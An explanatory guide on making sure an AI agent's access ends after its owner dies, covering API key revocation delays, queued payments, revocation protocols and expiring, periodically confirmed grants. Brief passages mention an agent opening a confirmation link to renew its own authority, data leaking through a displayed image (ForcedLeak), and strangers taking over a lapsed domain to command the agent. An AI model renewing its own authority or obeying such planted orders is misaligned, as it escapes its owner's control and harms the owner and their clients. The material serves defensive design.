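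A deleted API key may keep working for a while. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes ten trials at the security company Aikido. In each trial, researchers created a Google API key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until the key had failed for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for between about 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16, although Google stated on its deletion screen that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests."

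The delay depends on the type of credential. Google service account keys stopped working in about five seconds, and a newer type of key for its Gemini models stopped in about a minute. Google first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix", then reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delay may be shorter now.

Even a short delay can matter. Leon recounts that another researcher found a four-second delay at AWS during which a deleted key could create new credentials. Google's console has a button for restoring deleted keys, so deletion may also be reversible. Someone who later got into Helen's account could use that button, which is a reason to close the account too.

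### A payment that goes out after the shutdown

The hardest case for an executor is work that the agent delegated before it stopped. Zhu and Wang give an abstract example, which might look like this for Helen's agent.

At 9:00 the agent asks the payment service to reserve £900 for a supplier. It also puts a message in a queue that another company runs. The message instructs a separate program, the worker, to complete the payment at 18:00. At 10:00 the executor cancels the agent's task and receives a confirmation. At 10:05 the executor revokes the payment key, and the payment service confirms that too. At 10:10 the server reports that the agent's program has exited. At 18:00 the worker reads the message and completes the payment, and £900 leaves Helen's account.

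All three confirmations were true. The queue had accepted the message an hour before the first confirmation, and it keeps messages whether or not the sender still exists. The worker has its own login, and the payment service checked the agent's key only when the reservation was made.

Shutting down the worker would stop the payment but could also stop work that has nothing to do with Helen. Suppose her brother's company uses the same worker under its own authority. Its payments should continue, but if the executor leaves the worker running, Helen's £900 could go out as though the company had approved it. The shutdown has to end everything that depends on Helen's authority without ending what the company has separately authorised.

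### A cut-off, barriers and three verdicts

Zhu and Wang's protocol begins with a single cut-off. A permanent log records that Helen's authority has ended, and from then on nobody can create a key, task or delegation under that authority. The cut-off alone wouldn't stop the £900 payment, because the agent reserved the money and sent the message while it still had authority.

Every service that could still act on Helen's authority therefore puts up a barrier, after which it refuses any request that depends on that authority. If the payment service puts up its barrier at 11:00, it refuses a request the worker makes at 18:00. The services can't all put up their barriers at the same instant, so each one records what it accepted beforehand and issues a receipt for each item.

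That result depends on when the payment service last checks permission. If it makes no further check after the 9:00 reservation, the payment counts as accepted before the barrier. The £900 still goes out, but it appears on a receipt, so the executor knows to expect it and can try to recover it.

The protocol also has to account for messages in transit, because a sender can have nothing outstanding just after a message leaves, and the recipient can have nothing outstanding just before it arrives. Each message therefore has its own number, and the protocol matches every message sent under the old authority with one final outcome: a known recipient accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because they would still agree if one message went missing and another arrived twice.

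Work at a shared service can continue if it never relied on Helen's authority. Work that did rely on it can continue only if another current authority is sufficient by itself, and the service must record the switch to that authority for that exact operation. So the worker can keep making the brother's payments but can't include Helen's £900 among them.

The protocol then gives one of three verdicts:

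- Quiescent means that every barrier is in place and that the protocol has accounted for every earlier acceptance and every message. The old authority can't cause anything new.
- Not quiescent means that there is evidence of something still live, such as a message with no recorded outcome in otherwise complete records.
- Indeterminate means that evidence is missing or contradictory, perhaps because the queue company never replied.

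If one service has live work, the verdict is "not quiescent", even if another service hasn't answered. Waiting longer never turns an indeterminate verdict into a quiescent one. A quiescent verdict doesn't reverse earlier payments or mean that every program has stopped.

### How far the tests go

Zhu and Wang built a working version and ran it on 17 cases, all of which ended as they had specified. The most useful cases compared ways of stopping an action that was already scheduled, and showed that, at least in this system, a cut-off needed a barrier to work. The action went through in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case with a cut-off but no barrier. In both cases with a cut-off and a barrier, the system refused the action. It also refused the action after a restart, and when a program tried to act on out-of-date records.

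The results of a separate checking program matched all 17 outcomes. The program also rejected all 44 altered versions of the run records, even though their digital fingerprints had been recalculated to match the changes. This was a fairly demanding test, because the program had to detect that the recorded events broke the rules.

But Zhu and Wang wrote the cases, the system and the checker, and no real provider took part. The tests made no network requests and moved no money, and each "effect" was only a log entry. The tests are good evidence that the design behaves as intended, but not that a bank or mail provider could run it.

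The mathematical proof that a quiescent verdict is never wrong also assumes that somebody has listed every service through which the old authority could act, and that each of those services enforces its barrier and reports its state accurately. Zhu and Wang accept that some services offer no barrier, no reliable expiry and no way to find out what is pending. For those, the verdict has to be indeterminate, because an outsider can't tell whether the service has finished or is about to act.

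An executor can't add barriers to a payment company's systems, but some ordinary controls have nearly the same effect. Freezing the bank account could stop the £900 payment whichever program requests it, but only if the freeze covers money already reserved. The executor should therefore ask the payment service for a list of pending and scheduled payments and cancel each one.

### Other ways to confirm revocation

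*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a different failure, in which a revocation notice is received but never reaches some of the gateways that should enforce it. Gateways are programs that check an agent's permission before passing its request to a tool, and they keep a local copy of that permission.

The paper divides a revocation into six stages. The issuer records it, puts a notice in a queue, and gets an acknowledgement from the receiver, which then stores the notice. Then every gateway has to apply it, and somebody has to observe that no forbidden effect occurs. An issuer that reports success after the acknowledgement or the storage has skipped the last two stages, which matter most to an executor.

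To test this, the researchers set up eight gateways and two receivers, each passing notices to four gateways. They blocked the path between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the notice as usual, but 112 of 225 test requests still went through and created files or database entries. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a separate set of machines. After the researchers removed the block, the gateways refused every request.

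The researchers had assigned 112 requests to the four gateways they cut off, so the figure of 112 followed from the design and isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails in practice. In a smaller test, with one model and ten tasks, an agent chose its own actions. The gateways refused all 31 of its later requests when revocation worked, but allowed all 344 when the notice didn't get through, and 145 of those changed something.

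Liu and colleagues have stronger practical evidence than Zhu and Wang because they used a real login server and made real file and database changes. But their verdict is narrower. It covers a fixed list of gateways and requests over a fixed period, so it would miss the worker's £900 payment unless the list included the payment service. Zhu and Wang's protocol follows work from one service to another, but they haven't shown that real services can supply the evidence it needs.

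Under both proposals, missing evidence should never count as success. Liu and colleagues add that a late confirmation doesn't undo an earlier violation. If a payment goes out at 18:00 and the gateway confirms the revocation at 18:05, the record should still show the failure.

The draft standard *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) describes a single request for a login service to revoke all of a user's tokens, for instance when an employer dismisses the user. The service must revoke the refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. As under the older revocation standard, it should also cancel access tokens but doesn't have to.

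The service replies with code 204, which means that revocation has begun. It may, but need not, send a second notice when it finishes, so an employer that doesn't receive one can't tell whether revocation is complete. Liu and colleagues point out that even the second notice covers only the issuer's side and requires no evidence from gateways and no evidence of effects.

Helen's executor couldn't use the method anyway, because the request has to come from a party the service already recognises, such as an employer's login system. A request that names an employee might also not cover an agent that has its own identity. The status page for Parecki's proposal shows that the draft expired in August 2026 and never had any formal standing at the IETF.

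### An acceptance test

The executor can still test the shutdown directly by trying each old credential and trigger and recording what happens.

This requires a temporary copy of the secrets, which the executor should keep offline. Before revoking a key, the executor should use it for something harmless, such as reading an account balance, and check that the request succeeds. Otherwise a later refusal might only mean that somebody mistyped the key. If the executor isn't allowed to use Helen's credentials, the provider may be willing to run the test and confirm the result in writing.

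After revocation, the executor repeats the same request from a computer with a working connection. The item is closed if the provider refuses the credential as invalid or revoked, open if the request succeeds, and unresolved if the provider gives any other answer. For example, a payment that fails for lack of funds doesn't show whether the key works. Under the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, a 503 error in reply to a revocation request also leaves the item unresolved.

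If an old refresh token still works, testing it creates new credentials that the executor also has to revoke.

One refused request doesn't prove that a deleted key has stopped working. In one of Leon's trials, only 5% of requests were still succeeding a minute after deletion, so a single test then would have had a 95% chance of missing a working key. If each request had an independent 5% chance of success, the executor would need to send 59 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one succeed. Waiting is easier than sending that many. Leon advises treating the deletion of a Google key as a 30-minute operation, so the executor should test immediately and again after half an hour. If access tokens last longer, as Slack's 12-hour tokens do, the last test should come after they would have expired.

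Triggers are harder to test because a lack of response can have several causes. The executor can send the webhook a harmless message signed with the old secret, and email the agent from the domain under the executor's own name. Afterwards, the model provider's usage page should show no new requests. But if the server is switched off, the webhook won't respond, just as it wouldn't during a temporary outage. The webhook check stays unresolved until the executor has deleted the server and the supplier's settings no longer show a subscription.

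Helen's results might look like this after the first day:

| Item | Test | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox refresh token | Exchange it for an access token | Refused as revoked, twice | Closed |
| Accounting key | Request the list of clients | Refused as invalid, twice | Closed |
| Payment key | Request the balance, then check pending payments | Key refused, but a £900 payment is pending | Open |
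| Model API key | Request a one-word reply | Service unavailable | Unresolved |
| Supplier's webhook | Send a signed test message | No connection | Unresolved |
| Callback address | Check the application's registration | Address no longer listed | Closed |

The shutdown is complete only when every item is closed. Here it is still incomplete because a payment is pending, even though the payment service has refused the key. The executor should cancel the payment, retry the model key and delete the server. If a provider never gives a clear answer, the executor can close the account or remove whatever the credential gives access to, but the item should stay marked as unresolved until there is evidence that one of these worked.

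The test covers only the credentials on the list, so the executor should also check the bank statements, the sent mail and the accounting service's history for activity from anything the list missed. These checks should continue for at least one full cycle of the agent's least frequent task, which is three months if it prepares a quarterly return. An unexplained entry would suggest that another key or a queued job is still active.

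Each record should include the date and time, the last few characters of the credential and the provider's exact response. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that organisations too often treat withdrawing an AI system as only a technical step, and proposes a checklist that requires evidence an auditor can inspect. For a one-person business, a page of test results would do. Once every item is closed, the executor should destroy the copied secrets but keep paying for the domain, because clients may continue writing to Helen's address for years.

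## Setting up an agent so that its authority ends with its owner

Helen's executor has so much to do because none of the agent's access depended on Helen. While she is alive, she can set up the agent so that its authority expires unless she renews it. The agent will then stop within weeks of her death, even if nobody else knows it exists.

### A standing grant and a permission for each run

The design has two levels. The owner signs a standing grant with a fixed end date, but the agent can't act on that grant directly. At the start of each run, a separate program uses the grant to issue a permission that lasts only for that run. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, set out a version called AgentBound. For Helen's agent it would work like this:

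1. Helen signs a grant that names the agent, the most it may ever do (read the mailbox, pay bills up to £2,000 a month), how often it runs and the date the grant ends.
2. When a run is due, the program checks that the grant is genuine, that Helen hasn't revoked it and that the end date hasn't passed.
3. The program fetches the latest version of Helen's signed rules, which AgentBound calls a constitution. One rule might be that any new payee needs her approval.
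4. It issues a permission for this run with its own ID, a narrower scope, a short lifetime and a hash of the rules in force.
5. Before each action, it checks the permission, Helen's rules and a description of what the action does on the receiving site, such as whether anyone can reverse it. Each check permits the action, sends it for review or denies it, and the strictest answer wins.
6. The permission expires soon after the run. The next run starts again at step 2, which fails once the grant has ended.

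Step 3 lets Helen change a rule without reapproving the agent. After her death the program will keep fetching the last version she signed, so only the end date limits how long the agent keeps running. An action that needs review won't happen if nobody answers the request, but a stranger who takes over the address it is sent to could answer it.

Kaul and colleagues have published a design and a plan for testing it, but no results. They promise to release the code and benchmark later. None of the benchmark's five groups of test cases specifically covers standing grants. They exclude prompt injection from the threats AgentBound is meant to defend against, and they assume the agent can't act without going through the checks.

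That last assumption is a problem for Helen, because her payment service accepts her API key and doesn't recognize AgentBound permissions. South describes a gateway that could connect the two. The gateway holds the old key, checks the agent's newer permission and presents the key to the service on the agent's behalf. Once that permission ends, the gateway stops presenting the key, but the key still works until somebody revokes it.

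Few organisations seem to have reached this point. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that could reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let that person contest it afterwards.

### Asking the owner to confirm

A one-year grant would outlast Helen by six months on average. AgentBound doesn't require the owner to check in before a grant ends, but Helen could get the same effect by signing shorter grants more often.

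Suppose the owner confirms every 30 days, and each confirmation creates a new grant that lasts 44 days, which gives her a 14-day grace period if she is late. If she dies, the agent's authority lasts between 14 and 44 more days. At £2,000 a month, the agent could spend about £3,000 in 44 days, compared with more than £15,000 by the time a stranger could first register her domain.

The confirmation shouldn't be a link in an email, because Helen's agent reads her mailbox and might open the link itself, renewing its own authority. A stranger who had taken over the domain could open it too. South describes a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which sends a request to a device the user has already registered, with a message explaining what it is for. The user can answer hours later. South proposes CIBA for approving individual risky actions, but it would suit a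 monthly confirmation just as well.

Microsoft has begun to offer companies something similar. In May 2026, one of its employees told a customer in a Microsoft-hosted discussion that periodic reviews of agents were possible but still "handled manually" (Microsoft, 2026). *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes a later preview feature that lets administrators require periodic reconfirmation, with notices, a grace period and a penalty for failing to reconfirm.

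A separate policy in the same log covers idle agents. It notifies the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. The policy needs no premium licence, and administrators can exempt seasonal agents (Bradley, 2026, *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs*).

Like the inactivity limits on refresh tokens, this policy wouldn't catch a busy agent like Helen's, and it could disable one that files a quarterly return. An administrator can exempt the quarterly agent, but then the policy won't remove it after its owner leaves.

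### Confirmation dates and domain dates

A 44-day grant can outlast the owner's control of a domain. Suppose Helen confirms on day 0 and her domain, marshbooks.example, expires on day 1. A generic domain can become available 35 days after it expires, so a stranger could register hers on day 36. The agent would still have authority until day 44 and might obey the stranger for more than a week.

To prevent this, the following has to be true at each confirmation:

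days of registration left + 35 > confirmation interval + grace period

Helen could keep the interval and grace period under 35 days in total, for example by confirming every 30 days with 4 days of grace. Even if the domain expired just after she confirmed, the agent's authority would end on day 34. This works only if the domain hadn't already expired when she confirmed, which she should check on the registrar's account page, not in the public record.

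Alternatively, she could keep the 44 days and have the program accept a confirmation only if the domain has at least 10 days of registration left. The earliest release would then be day 45.

An early auction can defeat both fixes, because the 35 days apply only to a domain that the registrar deletes. GoDaddy's auction winner takes over on day 43, late enough for either fix to work, but a handover after three weeks would be too early.

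A stricter rule, under which the program requires at least 45 days of remaining registration at each confirmation, also covers auctions, because the domain can't expire until the agent's authority has ended. Helen only has to renew a few weeks earlier. The rule won't help if somebody breaks into her registrar account or a liquidator sells the domain before it expires. The program could also check the domain's status before every run, as PyPI does daily for its users' addresses.

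### Backup owners

Someone else can take over the confirmations if the owner has named them in advance. Microsoft's agent identity service divides the job between two roles, owner and sponsor. An owner in Microsoft's sense is a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials, and a company can name several. The sponsor decides whether the company should keep the agent.

A sponsor can disable an agent, which stops it from getting new tokens, but only an owner or administrator can re-enable it, according to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026). These limits make sense for a sponsor acting as a backup, because a mistaken or dishonest sponsor can interrupt the agent's work but can't restart an agent that someone else has stopped.

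When a sponsor leaves the company, the service reassigns the agent to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. The transfer happens without notice unless the company has set up a workflow to announce it. Microsoft warns that the agent then keeps its permissions while nobody knows they are responsible for it. The company's records would still look in order, because they would name a current employee for every agent.

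However, Microsoft also lists the transfer among the workflow tasks for administrators to add, which seems to conflict with the transfer being automatic. A company should test the transfer with a harmless agent before relying on it.

Periodic confirmation would expose a silent transfer. If the new sponsor must confirm within 30 days but doesn't know the agent exists, no confirmation will arrive and the agent will stop.

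A company can also make a group the sponsor, so that the agent still has a sponsor if one person leaves. Since the service's general release, Microsoft (2026) has accepted only two kinds of group, partly to make it quick to look up who is responsible for an agent. One is a dynamic group, whose membership follows a rule such as "everyone in the finance department". Any member of a sponsoring group can act, but members may each assume that someone else will.

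Regular confirmation becomes harder as the number of agents grows. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations registered more than 50 million agents in its Agent 365 product between May and November 2026. A manager who inherited 40 agents, each with a monthly confirmation, would get 480 requests a year, which could lead to the reflexive approval that South warns about. The manager could instead keep monthly confirmations only for agents that spend money, and confirm the rest once or twice a year.

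Helen has no manager, so she could ask her brother to be her backup and have the program notify him whenever she misses a confirmation. He would need a way to stop the agent, but not to give it orders or extend its grant.

### Keys in place of names

Helen's agent could stop trusting the name marshbooks.example and accept only orders signed with a private key on her phone. The phone would sign the text of each order together with a serial number and an expiry date. A conventional program on the server would check the signature against her public key before the message reaches the model as an order.

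A copy of the public key doesn't let anyone forge messages, as a copy of the shared secret used to sign webhooks would. An attacker who broke into the server could still replace the public key with their own.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, uses signatures in this way for purchases. The user signs a general instruction and normally also signs each particular purchase. If the user has authorised a task in advance, the agent can itself approve a purchase that exactly meets the user's conditions. If Helen signed such an instruction in January with no end date, it could still authorise purchases in September, six months after her death, because her signature shows that she gave the instruction but not whether she is still alive to withdraw it.

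Control of a key is also harder to recover than control of a name. Somebody who forgets a registrar password can recover the account by proving their identity, but nobody can reissue a lost private key. If Helen loses the phone that holds her key, she can't sign orders or confirm the next grant, so the agent will stop by day 44. Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the owner's signing key, and their design has no procedure for replacing a lost one.

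The obvious remedy, a link for setting up a new key, would undo the protection if it went to an address on marshbooks.example.

Helen could instead create three recovery keys and require any two of them to replace the one on her phone. She might keep one in a safe and give the others to her brother and her solicitor. If each had a 5% chance of going missing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least two would be about 0.7%. The losses wouldn't be independent if two of the keys were in the same house, because one fire could destroy both. A thief would also need two of the recovery keys to replace the one on her phone.

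But her brother and solicitor could use their two keys after her death to take control of the agent and keep it running. That may be what the family wants if the business is to continue. If not, Helen could set a 45-day waiting period before a replacement key takes effect. The last grant she signed would end during the wait, so the agent would stop before anyone else could restart it. The wait would also give her time, if she were alive, to cancel a replacement she hadn't asked for.

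A stolen phone is more dangerous than a lost one, because a thief who can unlock it can keep confirming every 30 days. Expiry doesn't protect against that, so Helen would need to use her recovery keys or stop the server.

### When the owner is only away

If the owner's three-week hospital stay falls at the wrong time, automatic expiry stops the agent just as it would if the owner had died. Bills go unpaid, an insurance policy might lapse, and customers who relied on the agent get no answer. If the agent also pays the domain registrar, stopping it could cause the domain to lapse, so registrar payments should never depend on the agent.

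The grace period determines how often this happens. Suppose Helen always confirms on the last day of the interval and goes into hospital for 21 days without warning. With a 30-day interval and 14 days of grace, the agent will stop if she is admitted during the last 7 days of the interval, which has a 23% chance of happening.

| Confirmation interval | Grace period | Longest authority | Confirmations a year | Chance that a 21-day stay stops the agent | Registration needed at confirmation |
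|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 days | 44 days | 12 | 23% | 10 days |
| 30 days | 4 days | 34 days | 12 | 57% | Domain not yet expired |
| 13 days | 21 days | 34 days | 28 | None | Domain not yet expired |
| 30 days | 21 days | 51 days | 12 | None | 17 days |

The last column assumes the registrar doesn't sell the domain early. Cutting the grace period to 4 days fixes the domain problem but makes a mistaken stop more than twice as likely. Confirming every 13 days avoids both problems, though Helen may tire of it. The last row is better for most owners, since it needs only 12 confirmations a year and a domain registration they can pay for well in advance.

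A planned trip is easier to handle because a 44-day grant covers six weeks away if Helen confirms on the day she leaves. She can probably also confirm from her phone while she is away.

Over ten years Helen may miss several confirmations because of illness, a broken phone or forgetfulness. Her death would account for only one lapse, so most lapses will be temporary, and the first response should be mild and easy to reverse.

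### Stopping, reading only or refusing new instructions

An agent whose owner misses a confirmation doesn't have to stop completely at once.

| Response | What the agent still does | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new instructions | Work the owner has already scheduled | Rent, insurance and other fixed payments to known payees |
| Read only | Reads and records, but sends and changes nothing outside | Watching for deadlines, collecting receipts, drafting accounts |
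| Stop fully | Nothing | Variable payments, changes to clients' books, public posts, anything that follows a remote file |

An agent that refuses new instructions can keep paying the essential bills without taking orders from a stranger. Helen has to set the payees and amounts in advance, because a payment based on a website's exchange rate would still depend on whoever controls the site.

The program that issues permissions should leave out access to the mailbox, webhooks and remote files, so that no new text reaches the agent and the setup doesn't rely on the model to ignore new orders. A bank standing order would pay the rent without an agent.

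A read-only agent can't spend money or alter a client's accounts, and when Helen comes home she will have a list of what she missed. The agent can still leak what it reads if it has any way to send data out. In ForcedLeak, displaying an image was enough. So the read-only mode should also block outside addresses, except for alerts to the backup person.

Agents that deal with customers don't fit any of these well. Every customer's message is new text, and an agent that only reads can't reply. If the owner of an online shop misses a confirmation, a conventional program could stop taking orders that nobody will ship and send each customer a fixed message saying the shop will reply late.

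Helen could combine the responses. If she hasn't confirmed by day 30, the agent stops accepting new instructions, continues only the fixed payments on her list, and her brother gets a message. If she still hasn't confirmed by day 51, it stops completely. A stranger who registered her domain on day 36 couldn't give the agent orders, because it would have stopped accepting them six days earlier. This gives her a three-week grace period without the gap that the 44-day grant left, as long as the domain was still registered when she last confirmed and the registrar doesn't sell it within 30 days of expiry.
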